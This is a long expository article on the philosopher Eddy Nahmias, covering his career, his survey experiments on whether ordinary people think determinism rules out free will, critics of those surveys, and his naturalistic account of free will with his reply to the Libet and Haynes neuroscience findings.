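# Eddy Nahmias: his career and his work on free will, neuroscience and robots

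## Education, posts and the start of experimental philosophy of free will

Eddy Nahmias is a philosopher at Georgia State University in Atlanta who works on free will, moral responsibility and how psychology and neuroscience bear on both. Since the early 2000s he has used surveys to find out what people with no training in philosophy think about free will. He argues that people could have free will even if every event followed from earlier ones by the laws of nature, and that neuroscience has not shown free will to be an illusion.

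Readers interested in artificial intelligence are most likely to come across Nahmias through two publications. In 2019 he published a chapter with Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall on when people say that humanoid robots have free will. He is also eighth of nine authors on a study of the language model GPT-4, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 299 US adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by the model, then guessed the source of each. They guessed significantly better than chance, possibly because they thought the model's answers were better.

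### Basic concepts

Nahmias uses "free will" to mean the control over their choices and actions that people need to deserve praise or blame. To be morally responsible is to deserve praise, blame, reward or punishment for what one does. His definition of free will leaves open what this control consists of and whether humans have it.

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time allow only one possible state at any other time. People often confuse this with fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone wants or tries, as when Oedipus does all he can to avoid his fate and meets it anyway. Determinism does not imply fatalism. Nahmias told Richard Marshall in an interview for the magazine 3:AM that what happens in a deterministic future depends on what people do in the present. He also objects to saying that the past is "controlling"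 us, since the Big Bang did not plan anyone's life.

Compatibilists think that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists think that they couldn't. Incompatibilists include libertarians, who think that people do have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and sceptics, who think that nobody has free will. Nahmias calls himself a "cagey compatibilist" because he thinks that free will faces other threats even if determinism isn't one.

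Experimental philosophy here means using surveys and experiments to find out how people judge philosophical cases, and why. Philosophers call such judgments intuitions when people make them spontaneously, without working them out from a theory. Researchers usually run vignette studies, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it, and different groups read slightly different versions. If two randomly chosen groups read stories that differ in only one respect, and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the story very probably caused the difference in answers.

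The best-known example comes from Joshua Knobe, now at Yale. *Polling as Pedagogy* (Nadelhoffer and Nahmias, 2008) reprints it for classroom use. The chairman of a company hears that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he cares only about profit, and the program goes ahead and harms the environment. Most readers say that he harmed it intentionally. When "harm" is changed to "help" and the rest of the story stays the same, most say that he did not help it intentionally. Nobody had predicted by reflection alone that the moral quality of a side effect would affect judgments about what someone intended.

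### From Emory to Georgia State

Nahmias took his first degree in English at Emory University in Atlanta, with a thesis on T. S. Eliot and Toni Morrison. He had expected literature to give him the most room to draw on every other field. He recalls, while warning that his memory is bad, that the philosophical questions in the books interested him most, so he moved to philosophy. He studied psychology, neuroscience and primatology alongside it. He suspects that he came to free will through a worry he thinks most people share, that science might explain human behaviour without giving conscious thought any role.

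He received his PhD from Duke University in 2001. His dissertation, *Free Will and the Knowledge Condition*, already contains much of his later programme. Its first chapter argues that philosophers should stop organising the subject around whether free will is compatible with determinism, because most of the threats that people blame on determinism have other sources. Nahmias compared the problem to a many-headed monster whose heads a philosopher has to tell apart and take on one at a time. The dissertation instead proposes a "Knowledge Condition", which says that a person has free will to the extent that she can know her conflicting motives, know which of them she really wants to act on, and know how to act accordingly. If that is right, the serious threat to free will comes from evidence that people do not know why they do what they do. The third chapter discusses experiments in social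 psychology that seem to provide such evidence. Nahmias replies that their reach is limited, and that learning about such findings may even increase a person's free will by increasing her self-knowledge.

He went on to Florida State University, whose honors program gave him a teaching award and whose students became the subjects of his first surveys. By early 2008 he was at Georgia State. *Graham from Wake Forest to Georgia State* (2008), a Leiter Reports blog post about a senior appointment there, describes him as "a leading young experimental philosopher" helping to develop the university's Brains and Behavior Program. He has stayed at Georgia State, and an author's note for a book he co-edited in 2010 lists him as associate professor of philosophy and neuroscience. In February 2022, when he was a guest on a philosophy podcast, he described himself on Plato's Cave's *Eddy Nahmias* as professor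 and chair of the Philosophy Department and associate faculty member of the Neuroscience Institute. Closer To Truth's undated profile, *Eddy Nahmias*, adds that the Templeton Foundation has funded his work through two of its projects, one on wisdom and one on free will.

### The first surveys

Nahmias began the survey work in 2002 with Thomas Nadelhoffer, Stephen Morris and Jason Turner, and he credits Knobe with helping the group get started. Nadelhoffer took his doctorate at Florida State and now teaches at the College of Charleston. The group set out to test a claim that incompatibilists had made for years without checking. Robert Kane, a leading libertarian, had written that "most ordinary persons start out as natural incompatibilists" and that philosophers have to argue them out of it. Derk Pereboom and Timothy O'Connor had said much the same about beginning students.

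If common sense is incompatibilist, compatibilists must explain why it is wrong. Otherwise, incompatibilists can't appeal to the ordinary concept of free will and need another reason for demanding so much, because the more a theory demands of free will, the more ways there are for people to lack it. The four philosophers wrote stories set in deterministic universes and gave them to Florida State students who had never studied the question. Most of the students judged that the people in the stories acted freely and were responsible for what they did. The main paper, *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, came out in 2006.

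Nahmias recalls arguing against the name "experimental philosophy" when Knobe proposed it for the new movement. He thought "experimental" made it sound as if they were trying out a new drug, or doing experiments instead of philosophy. He also disliked the fashionable abbreviation "x-phi" and the burning armchair that enthusiasts adopted as an emblem. He later conceded that "experimental philosophy" had served the movement well as a name.

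Nahmias was one of several founders of experimental philosophy. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* counts the 2006 paper among the first contemporary work in the field, and adds that later studies have disputed its conclusion. But Stephen Stich had been doing related work since the 1980s, and in 2001 he, Jonathan Weinberg and Shaun Nichols published survey results on how people in different cultures apply the concept of knowledge. Robert Woolfolk and John Doris published a paper on responsibility in 2002, and Knobe's studies of intentional action appeared in 2003. Nahmias and his three co-authors were, however, the first to make a sustained test of the claim that ordinary people find determinism and free will incompatible.

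Nahmias worked with other collaborators as his questions changed. He, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran tested whether descriptions of the brain trouble people more than determinism does (2007). He and Dylan Murray studied why a minority of participants give incompatibilist answers (2011). Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter ran experiments with him about brain scanners that predict every decision, and Allen and Loveall worked with him on robots.

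### What a survey can settle

Nahmias makes only modest claims for surveys on their own. In *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy* (2007), Nadelhoffer and Nahmias wrote that a theory that fits ordinary beliefs and practices should have "squatters' rights", meaning that it stands until someone finds a good reason to reject it. The fit doesn't make the theory true. A philosopher whose theory conflicts with common sense can still explain the common view as a mistake or recommend that people revise it, but both require knowing what the common view is. Philosophers who consult their own reactions, or a few friends and students, are badly placed to know, because they are a small, self-selected group with similar educations and theories to protect.

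The same paper distinguishes three kinds of experimental philosophy. In "experimental analysis", researchers study what people think about a case to test claims about common sense. In "experimental descriptivism", they study which psychological processes produce the judgment, as Joshua Greene did by imaging people's brains while they read moral dilemmas. In "experimental restrictionism", they collect evidence that intuitions vary with culture, or with something as irrelevant as question order, and conclude that philosophers should stop using intuitions as evidence. The 2006 paper is experimental analysis. Nahmias soon began studying the psychological processes as well, but he has never adopted restrictionism, and he told Marshall that philosophers should still do most of their work in the armchair, or better, in "a circle of armchairs".

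The philosopher Antti Kauppinen had attacked experimental philosophy as a whole. He argued that surveys capture only surface intuitions, which are whatever respondents happen to say under whatever conditions. Philosophers, he said, care about robust intuitions, which competent speakers would have under ideal conditions and for reasons related to the meaning of the words. He thought only dialogue and reflection could bring these out.

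Nadelhoffer and Nahmias answered partly by pointing out that experimenters take precautions, such as excluding participants who fail comprehension questions, varying the order of the cases, and asking people to explain their answers afterwards. Experimenters can also test a suspected distortion directly. Alfred Mele had suggested that people call the chairman's harm intentional only because they assume that anyone blameworthy must have acted intentionally, and that reminding them of ordinary negligence would correct this. Knobe and Nadelhoffer therefore had participants first read about a drunk driver. Nearly all of them blamed the driver but denied that he killed on purpose, and they then judged the chairman's case as earlier participants had.

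That is a good reply to the charge that experiments can never get beneath the surface. It is a weaker defence of the studies Kauppinen was criticising, most of which took one quick answer from each person. The two authors proposed running dialogue as a controlled experiment, but the only trial they could cite, by graduate students at Florida State, was inconclusive because of flaws in its design. They also conceded that individual mistakes cancel out statistically only if participants do not all misread a story in the same direction. Much of the later dispute over the free will surveys concerns this possibility.

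Kauppinen also asked why participants who share a concept would split over how to apply it. If they don't share one, he argued, those who answer "yes" and those who answer "no" are not disagreeing. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias replied that it is right to count majorities when testing a claim about majorities, such as Galen Strawson's claim about what "almost all human beings believe". This seems correct, but it also shows the method's limits, since a headcount can refute Kane's claim about ordinary persons without showing what free will is.

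Weinberg (2026), in *Where Intuitions Conflict*, reports on a later paper in which Knobe argues that a split in survey answers need not mean that some people are compatibilists and others incompatibilists. Knobe thinks the same person often feels drawn to both views. If so, the answer to a yes-or-no question shows only which inclination was stronger at the time, and even if 75 per cent of people answered "yes", nearly everyone could have felt some attraction to "no". Nadelhoffer and Nahmias had suggested in 2007 that descriptivists study conflicts within individuals, among other things, but the early surveys could not detect them.

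### The classroom, the anthology and the unfinished book

While collecting survey data, Nadelhoffer and Nahmias noticed that students who had filled in a questionnaire argued better afterwards, and they began handing out questionnaires even when they had no study to run. *Polling as Pedagogy* describes the procedure. Before any reading or lecture on a topic, students get a written thought experiment and about five minutes to consider it alone. They tick "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and write their reasons on the back. The teacher puts the totals on the board, and the minority then has to defend its answer to the majority, who are usually curious why anyone would give it.

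Compared with a show of hands, this gives shy students time to commit themselves and gives the teacher an accurate count. It also guards against the teacher's influence. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias admit that a compatibilist can easily present determinism in a way that leads the class to vote for compatibilism, and they advise teachers to hide their own view until the votes are in. Nahmias also had in mind a larger complaint, that Plato's Socrates too often delivers a monologue to people who murmur their agreement, and that the same happens in many classes that claim to follow the Socratic method.

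Nahmias edited *Moral Psychology: Historical and Contemporary Readings* (2010) with Nadelhoffer and Nichols. The anthology combines classic philosophical texts on how moral thought works with recent research by psychologists. He also co-edited a French collection on experimental philosophy (2012) and a volume of essays in honour of the philosopher Owen Flanagan (2020).

His own book, *Rediscovering Free Will*, has taken longer. The author's note in the 2010 anthology, which The Portobello Bookshop's *Eddy Nahmias* reproduces, lists it as forthcoming. He was still writing it when he spoke to Marshall a few years later, and the Closer To Truth profile describes it as a work in progress that will set out a naturalistic theory of free will and respond to the scientific challenges to it. His publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, runs to 2024 and does not include the book.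 For now, readers have to piece together his position from articles, book chapters and a few essays for newspapers and magazines.

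## Survey experiments on whether determinism rules out free will

Other philosophers shared Kane's view that ordinary people start out as incompatibilists. Galen Strawson wrote that people naturally see determinism as a threat to freedom and responsibility, and Laura Ekstrom wrote that "we come to the table, nearly all of us, as pretheoretic incompatibilists". In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) derived a testable prediction from these claims. If the claims are right, most people who read about a deterministic universe should judge that its inhabitants do not act of their own free will and are not morally responsible for what they do.

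The stories described determinism without naming it because, in early trials, some students had defined the word as "the lack of free will" and many others had thought it meant being resolute. Nahmias and the same co-authors reported these answers in a companion paper, *Surveying Freedom* (2005). The stories also left out fate, compulsion and secret manipulators, which might trouble readers for reasons other than determinism.

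### Three deterministic stories

In one story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall's birth, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on January 26, 2195, and he does. Other participants read that Jeremy saves a child or goes jogging. In a second story, a universe starts over again and again from the same conditions and with the same laws, so a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace every time. The third is about identical twins in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Fred, adopted by the selfish Jerksons, finds a wallet containing $1,000 and keeps it, while Barney, adopted by the kindly Kindersons, finds one and returns it.

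Nahmias and colleagues report these shares of "yes" answers from their Florida State students:

| Story | Acted of own free will | Morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

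Only 18 to 22 people answered each of these questions about Jeremy, and about 35 answered each question about the twins, so some of the majorities could be due to chance. For example, 15 of 22 students said that Jeremy saved the child freely, and 21 of 35 blamed Fred. But every majority went against the prediction, and pilot versions of the Jeremy story gave similar results, usually between 70 and 85 per cent. Two of the four authors were incompatibilists, which makes it less likely that the team slanted the stories on purpose.

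Answers about whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise were less consistent. Two thirds said that he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 8 of 21 said that he could have chosen not to save the child, and 6 of 14 that he could have chosen not to go jogging. Some people may therefore think, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, that a person can act freely without having had an alternative. Nahmias and his co-authors concluded that incompatibilists could no longer claim without evidence that common sense was on their side, but not that ordinary people are compatibilists.

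### Jill and the comprehension check

The Jill story has no predicting computer, so readers can react only to the determinism. Nahmias later tightened the wording, adding that the initial conditions and the laws "cause the exact same events" each time. He told Marshall that 82 per cent of those who passed the comprehension questions judged that Jill has free will, is fully responsible and deserves blame. These participants had also agreed that Jill has to decide to steal, given everything that happened earlier, but 75 per cent still said that she has a choice.

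That last figure bears on Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, the best-known argument for incompatibilism. Van Inwagen argues that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. His second premise is that if nobody has a choice about two things, and together they guarantee a third, then nobody has a choice about the third. Under determinism the past and the laws guarantee every action, so nobody has a choice about any action. People who say that Jill has a choice either reject the second premise or mean something else by "choice". Nahmias favours the latter explanation. He argues that when we say a leaf could have landed elsewhere, we mean that it would have done so if the wind had been a little different, which is consistent with determinism. He thinks "could have chosen otherwise" works in the same way, although human choices are far more complex.

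The 82 per cent figure excludes everyone who failed the check. This is reasonable because participants were asked what would follow if the story were true, and anyone who refused to suppose that it was true answered a different question. But the refusal may itself express incompatibilism, since a participant may reason that Jill is obviously free and that her decision therefore can't come out the same every time. Nahmias and his co-authors acknowledged in 2005 that some of the people they excluded may have reasoned this way.

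Suppose that 100 people read the story and 20 fail the check. If 82 per cent of the remaining 80 call Jill free, that is about 66 people. If all 20 failed because they think that free decisions cannot be deterministic, then the share of compatibilists falls from 82 per cent to about 66 per cent, a much smaller majority.

### Thoughts and plans, or brain chemistry

Exclusions had a large effect in the next experiment. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (2006), Nahmias suggested that people fear determinism less than reductionism, by which he meant explanations of behaviour that seem to give the mind no role. He invented a planet, Erta, whose inhabitants resemble us but have far more advanced science. One group read that Ertan neuroscientists had traced every decision to chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain, and these to genes and physical environment. The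 other group read that Ertan psychologists had traced every decision to thoughts, desires and plans, and these to genes and upbringing. In both stories, earlier events completely cause every decision.

Four of 22 readers of the brain version (18 per cent) said that Ertans act of their own free will, compared with 18 of 25 readers of the psychological version (72 per cent). The shares who said that Ertans deserve credit or blame were 19 and 77 per cent. Determinism alone cannot explain the difference, since both versions included it.

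These figures cover only those who passed the check. About a third of the people who read the brain version failed it, and 75 per cent of those who failed had called the Ertans free. Including them would raise the figure for the brain version from 18 per cent to roughly 37. Results for the psychological version would hardly change, so the gap would shrink from 54 percentage points to about 30. The exclusions look justified here, because many of those who failed explained that Ertans are like us and that brain chemistry can't account for everything we do. They had rejected the story, so their answers don't show that they thought it was compatible with free will.

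Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran used the same contrast in their 2007 study. Nahmias told Marshall that people were again untroubled by determinism that worked through thoughts, desires and plans, but again denied freedom and responsibility when it worked through neural processes. Björnsson describes the outcome in much the same way in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*, but explains it differently. A libertarian could also argue that readers of the psychological version may have assumed that Ertans choose their thoughts and plans in some undetermined way, and that only the brain version made readers recognize the determinism. Nahmias admitted that further testing might support this. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson discuss a story he tried later, about a brain scanner that reveals people's decisions before they are aware of making them.

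### Abstract and concrete questions

The most influential evidence on the other side came from *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), in which Nichols and Knobe described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including a man's decision to have French fries, so given the past, his decision "had to happen". In Universe B the same holds for everything except human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students said our universe is more like B.

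One group then answered the abstract question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72 per cent said Bill is fully responsible. When the researchers cut Bill's story to a single sentence, 50 per cent said so.

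Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion made the difference, so they kept the question concrete and varied only the crime. Most people said that a rapist in Universe A could be fully responsible, and most said that a tax cheat there could not. In Universe B, most said that either man could be. Nichols and Knobe inferred that people hold an incompatibilist theory and that anger at a vivid crime keeps them from applying it. If so, the compatibilist answers in Nahmias's surveys are mistakes by people's own standards. Nichols and Knobe presented their account as the best explanation so far, but left open that emotion might be part of how people normally, and competently, judge responsibility.

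Nahmias had already answered an earlier version of this work in *Folk Fears*. He objected that the phrase "had to happen" could confuse readers. Determinism means that, necessarily, if the past and the laws are as they are, the decision follows, or □((P ∧ L) → D). It does not mean that the decision is necessary, or (P ∧ L) → □D, because the past could have been different. Readers who learn that decisions in B do not have to happen may conclude that decisions in A are inevitable whatever came before. This confusion could explain why so many gave incompatibilist answers to the abstract question, but it cannot explain why fewer did so in Bill's case, because, as Nichols and Knobe point out, both groups read the same description.

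Nahmias agreed that emotion affects judgments of responsibility but thought, following P. F. Strawson, that such judgments properly grow out of reactions like resentment and gratitude. If he is right, an emotional answer need not be mistaken. *Explaining Compatibilist Intuitions About Moral Responsibility* similarly argues that a role for emotion is not enough to show that people are making an error. The emotional explanation also does not fit one of Nahmias's own results well. In that study, 79 per cent had said that Jeremy goes jogging of his own free will, and jogging does not make people angry. However, that group had only 19 members and answered a question about free will, whereas Nichols and Knobe asked about full moral responsibility.

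The difference between abstract and concrete questions has been replicated. When Björnsson asked 155 people recruited online both questions, average agreement that someone in Universe A can be fully responsible was 2.37 on a six-point scale for the abstract question and 3.58 for the concrete question about Bill. Because the second average is very close to the midpoint and individual answers varied widely, the population looks more divided than compatibilist.

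### Bypassing and the error theory

Nahmias next tried to explain why some people give incompatibilist answers. His explanation relies on what he calls bypassing, the idea that a person's conscious thoughts and decisions play no causal part in what the person does. Someone whose mind is bypassed would have done the same thing whatever she had thought or wanted. Determinism does not imply bypassing. In Jill's universe, she steals the necklace because she decides to, even though earlier events led to her decision.

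In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2012, in print 2014), Murray and Nahmias tested whether people draw the inference anyway. Participants read about either Universe A or the re-created universe, and answered either abstract questions or questions about Bill or Jill. On six-point scales, they rated three statements about free will, responsibility and blame. They also rated four statements about bypassing: that a person's decisions "have no effect" on what they are caused to do, that the same is true of their wants, that it is true of their beliefs, and that people have no control.

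The two sets of answers moved together. Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, cite a correlation of −0.734 from the study, which means that the more strongly people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less freedom and responsibility they granted. Each score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Murray and Nahmias then used a method called mediation analysis to ask whether bypassing explained why the two abstract descriptions produced different verdicts. It requires four results:

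- the description a person read predicts her verdict on freedom and responsibility;
- the description also predicts her bypassing score;
- the bypassing score predicts the verdict;
- once the analysis holds the bypassing score constant, the description no longer predicts the verdict.

They found all four. Nahmias told Marshall that almost everyone who denied freedom and responsibility also said the agents' mental states had no effect. He added that the vast majority of those who avoided this mistake said agents in deterministic worlds can be free and responsible.

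This gives Nahmias an error theory, which explains why people hold a view by tracing it to a mistake. On this theory, people who deny that anyone is free in Universe A are reacting to bypassing, which would destroy free will, and not to determinism, so their answers don't support incompatibilism.

Even if this is right, it does not affect the main philosophical arguments. In *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, Björnsson and Pereboom (2014) distinguish two arguments that free will is an illusion. One is that the relevant kind of willing has no effects. The other, more common among philosophers, is that it has effects but people still lack enough control. The error theory is about untrained people's first reactions, which mattered because incompatibilists had appealed to them.

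### Which judgment comes first

Mediation analysis assumes a direction of causation and cannot establish it. Rose and Nichols compare the problem to rain and wet roads, which predict each other even though only the rain causes the wet roads. Participants might first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, and then infer that decisions there have no effect. Murray and Nahmias tested this reversed model themselves, and it also passed.

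Rose and Nichols therefore ran a new study. All 60 participants read about both universes, then answered the freedom and bypassing questions about either A or B. A computer search for the causal model that best fitted the answers found the reversed order, in which determinism leads people to deny freedom, and that denial leads them to judge that bypassing occurs. The study weakens Murray and Nahmias's claim but doesn't settle the matter, because such searches need enough data to be reliable and 60 people is not many.

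Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. Knobe asked people about computers in a deterministic universe, and they tended to say that a computer's programs and data do affect what it does. People gave similar answers about whether emotions affect facial expressions and, in another group's study, about what makes volcanoes erupt. If people simply misunderstood determinism, they should misunderstand it for computers too. They seem to think determinism would disrupt human decision-making in particular.

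In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a post of May 2 on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe (2025) says he thinks bypassing answers show what people really believe. If participants in a survey on abortion said that aborted fetuses go to hell, he argues, researchers would not rewrite the questions until participants stopped saying so. People also say that someone in a deterministic universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe concludes that they hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, on which determinism rules out even ordinary self-control.

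Nahmias and his co-authors had already offered a reply in *Surveying Freedom*. They argued that if people reject free will because a description suggests that decisions do nothing, this shows only that they find free will incompatible with decisions that do nothing. Knobe is right that researchers should report the bypassing belief rather than design their studies to eliminate it. But a sincere belief can still be mistaken about determinism, and a verdict that rests on a mistake is poor evidence for a philosophical thesis. Nahmias can therefore discount the verdict if the bypassing belief comes first, but not if people infer bypassing from a prior conviction that determined agents aren't free.

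Participants may also be less mistaken than Nahmias supposes. Björnsson proposes that people hold someone responsible when they see her motives as the significant explanation of what happened. A story that traces everything back to the beginning of the universe draws attention to remote causes and makes motives look like mere links in a chain. A participant who sees things this way might agree that decisions "have no effect" and mean only that decisions add nothing of their own.

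### Do participants understand determinism?

Compatibilist answers may rest on a mistake too. Someone who says that Jill is free may have missed that the story is deterministic, or may have unknowingly added some indeterminism to it. In the comments under Knobe's post, Samuel Murray (not the Dylan Murray of the error theory) described a study he had run with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis. A fair number of participants overstated determinism, agreeing that it makes no sense to say that the person made his own choice and that he will act as he does "no matter what". The same participants also denied determinism by agreeing that there was a slight chance he could have chosen differently even if everything beforehand, including the laws of nature, had been exactly the same.

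Nahmias can point to his comprehension checks. The original check asked whether Jill makes the same decision every time the universe starts over. This identifies people who missed the repetition, but a reader could pass it while thinking that Jill just happens to choose the same way each time. A later check was much stricter, requiring participants to agree that she has to decide as she does. The 82 and 75 per cent figures come from people who passed this later check.

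Even so, Nahmias has found that many people do not think in deterministic terms. For *Folk Fears* he asked 99 students whether a lightning strike, an ice cream order and a theft would happen again if the universe restarted from the same conditions. Forty said no to all three, 30 said yes to all three, and the rest gave mixed answers. Only 9 thought that the lightning would repeat but the human choices would not. Nahmias used this result against Nichols, who had argued that people regard human choices as specially undetermined. The answers also mean that many readers of a story like Jill's have to suppose something they find implausible.

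Other critics have changed the questions. *Is compatibilism intuitive?* (2018) adds short interviews to the surveys and argues that Nahmias's various descriptions of determinism are not equivalent, so results from one cannot simply support results from another. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* drew participants' attention to the difference between being able to do otherwise if the past had been different and being able to do otherwise with the past exactly as it was. Most answers were then incompatibilist, which counts directly against Nahmias's view that people ordinarily care only about the first ability.

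Feltz and Millan (2015), in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions*, used Nahmias's strategy to argue that compatibilist intuitions are mistaken. In five studies they found that people can tell determinism from fatalism, but that a large share still call a person free when fate makes the action certain. They suspected that such people would grant free will whatever the story said. Andow and Cova (2016), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, replied that a compatibilist can consistently call a person free in such cases, as long as the action still comes from the person.

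*Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* lists about as many studies for natural incompatibilism as for natural compatibilism. Nadelhoffer, a co-author of the 2006 paper, is an author of studies on both lists. Evidence from outside the United States is more limited and favours the incompatibilists on the abstract question of whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be responsible. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2010), whom Rose and Nichols cite, asked students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia, and majorities in all four places said no.

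Samuel Murray takes the inconsistent answers as a sign that people without philosophical training have no concept of determinism, so surveys have no common view to discover. Knobe thinks the answers suggest that the same person feels drawn to both views, and that philosophers differ only in feeling more need to resolve the conflict. In *Indirect Freedom*, a book that The Experimental Philosophy Blog announced in January 2026, Andrew James Latham accepts that people do not believe in free action in a deterministic universe. But he argues that their concept of free will is conditional, requiring indeterminism only if our universe is in fact indeterministic. Nahmias and his co-authors had raised a similar idea in 2005, when they wondered whether people might want libertarian freedom but settle for less if determinism turned out to be true.

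## His account of free will and his reply to neuroscience

Surveys can show what people think free will is, but not whether they have it. To argue that they do, Nahmias needs to explain what free will consists of and answer the scientists who say brain research has ruled it out.

### Imagination, reasoning and self-control

In *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment* (2016), Nahmias identifies free will with a set of psychological capacities. A person has free will if she can imagine different things she might do, choose among them and control her actions accordingly, so that she is the author of what she does. He thinks philosophers have neglected imagination in particular. His opening example is someone writing a paper or a short story, who has to think of possible first lines before she can pick one.

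People have these capacities to different degrees, and some get far fewer chances than others to develop and use them. Nahmias therefore prefers to ask how much free will people have, and when, rather than whether they have any. In *E4 Eddy Nahmias*, an episode of the podcast Free Will Matters, he told Amaya that a 17-year-old criminal is less responsible than a 25-year-old one because the younger one's capacity for rational self-control is less developed.

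Nahmias holds that imagining options, evaluating them and deciding are each identical with, or realized in, complex neural processes that obey the laws of nature. He calls this thesis neuronaturalism in *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting* (2018). When someone weighs up two job offers, the weighing up happens in her brain, so it makes no sense to ask whether she or her brain made the decision.

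### The Confident Agent

Libertarians think that a free person must have these capacities and also be able to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, with the same past, laws of nature, thoughts and desires. In *Close Calls and the Confident Agent*, Nahmias (2006) asks why anyone would want that ability.

Nahmias argues that the ability to choose differently, even with the same reasons, appeals to us only in "close calls", when we have finished deliberating and still don't know what we really want. Someone torn between working on a paper and going dancing may well want both options to stay open. But if she is sure that she wants to work, a real chance that she will go dancing anyway, with her reasons unchanged, only reduces her control.

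Several libertarians agree that close calls have a special role in free will. Van Inwagen thinks people exercise free will only when duty or long-term interest conflicts with immediate desire, or when they must choose between values they cannot compare. Kane thinks the indeterminism needed for free will occurs when someone torn between options makes a decision.

Nahmias asks readers to imagine a woman who deliberates as everyone does but always ends up confident. A friend asks for help with moving house on a day when she had planned to go to the lake. She considers how much she needs a rest, remembers that the friend helped her move last year, and decides to help. She would still like to go to the lake, but she has no doubt about what to do, and she does it. Her whole life goes like this. The argument then runs as follows:

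1. According to these libertarians, free will requires the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, and that ability requires close calls.
2. The Confident Agent never faces a close call.
3. So, according to these libertarians, she has no free will.
4. But she plainly seems to have it.
5. So free will does not seem to require an ability that only close calls can provide.

Kane had described people who are never tempted to do otherwise as "moral or prudential robots". Nahmias replies that the Confident Agent starts out uncertain, responds to reasons and may decide to do something immoral. Another objection is that she didn't choose which considerations came to mind. She might have forgotten that she strained her back the last time she moved. Nahmias answers that nobody can choose to think of a particular consideration, because choosing it would require already thinking of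 it. A libertarian might also say that the Confident Agent has the power to act against her decision and never uses it. Nahmias finds it odd to make her freedom depend on a power she would never want to use.

He admits that Premise 4 rests on intuition. He cites psychological studies in which people attributed more freedom to someone acting on a clear preference than to someone choosing between nearly equal options. But even if the first person is more free, the ability to do otherwise could still be relevant, and the incompatibilist answers in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* suggest that many people care about it.

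Nahmias also argues from what an agent would want to what she needs in order to be responsible. He considers a businessman who once decided, confidently, to put himself first and who later embezzles without a qualm. He says it would be bizarre to search the man's biography for a decision that was a close call before blaming him. A libertarian can reply that it is unfair to blame the man if nothing he ever did could have gone differently, even though he never wished for an alternative.

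Source incompatibilists can accept the whole argument. They think that determinism rules out free will because it prevents people from being the ultimate source of their actions, whether or not they have alternatives. Nothing in the story makes the Confident Agent the ultimate source of her actions. Nahmias acknowledges this, and he would count it as progress if more of his opponents retreated to this position, which he considers even more controversial.

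### The Libet and Haynes experiments

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a clock, and to note when they felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity that usually precedes movement. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* puts the start of the readiness potential about 550 milliseconds before the movement and the reported urge about 200 milliseconds before it.

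John-Dylan Haynes and his colleagues in Berlin used brain scanners to look for earlier signs of a choice. In 2008 their participants pressed a left or right button, and brain activity carried information about the choice about seven seconds before they were aware of it. In 2013 participants chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and the researchers could predict the choice four seconds ahead. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

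Haynes commented that "the brain is making the decision before the person". The biologist Jerry Coyne covered the 2013 experiment on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013). He has also written that none of our choices results from a free and conscious decision. The neuroscientist Sam Harris calls people "biochemical puppets". Nahmias calls such writers "willusionists". They reason that unconscious brain activity settles what people do before they are aware of deciding, that this holds for decisions in general, and that free will is therefore an illusion.

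### Nahmias's reply

Nahmias gave Marshall the outline of a reply that he has made in several places. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The experiments show that free will is an illusion only if (a) free will requires a non-physical mind, or (b) the brain processes that underlie conscious thought are bypassed.
2. There is no good reason to accept (a).
3. The experiments do not establish (b).
4. So the experiments do not show that free will is an illusion.

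Coyne accepts something like (a), since he defines free will as a power to free the workings of the brain from the laws of physics. Nahmias replies that general evidence against souls would be enough to show that no such power exists, without brain scans, and that the timing of wrist movements would add little.

He also denies that most people define free will this way, although his evidence is less decisive than he suggests. Nahmias and Thompson cite a survey of 330 Americans in which 82 per cent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence. Only 30 per cent agreed that people without non-physical souls would lack free will, but another third were neutral, so only slightly more than a third can have disagreed. The survey is evidence against Coyne's claim about the ordinary view, but it does not show that most people hold the opposite view.

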